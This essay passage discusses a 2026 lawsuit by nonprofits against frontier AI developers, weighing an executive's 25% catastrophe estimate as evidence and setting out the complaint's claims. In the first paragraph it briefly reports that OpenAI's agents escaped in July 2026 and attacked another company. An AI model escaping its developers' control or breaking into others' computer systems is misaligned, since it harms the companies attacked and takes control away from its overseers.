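A personal estimate can be useful evidence in court even if it is inaccurate. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of knowingly creating catastrophic risks. Amodei's 25% estimate is good evidence that he believed his industry was dangerous, as long as he was sincere, but it is much weaker evidence that the danger is real. To prove the danger is real, the nonprofits need facts that a judge can examine, such as the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on another company, which the complaint opens with.

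The nonprofits may not need to prove any probability of extinction. Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. A judge could decide whether AI agents unlawfully broke into computers without deciding whether AI will kill everyone. But the case also covers future dangers. The complaint calls five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and using AI to improve itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November, the day after the nonprofits sued.

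The executives' statements partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification. A company can hardly say that only unreasonable people believe in a serious risk if its own head has put that risk at one in four. But he has not shown how he reached that figure, so neither a judge nor the public can examine his reasoning. The lawsuit also gives other executives a reason to keep their estimates private, and if they do, the public will know less about what the people building AI believe.
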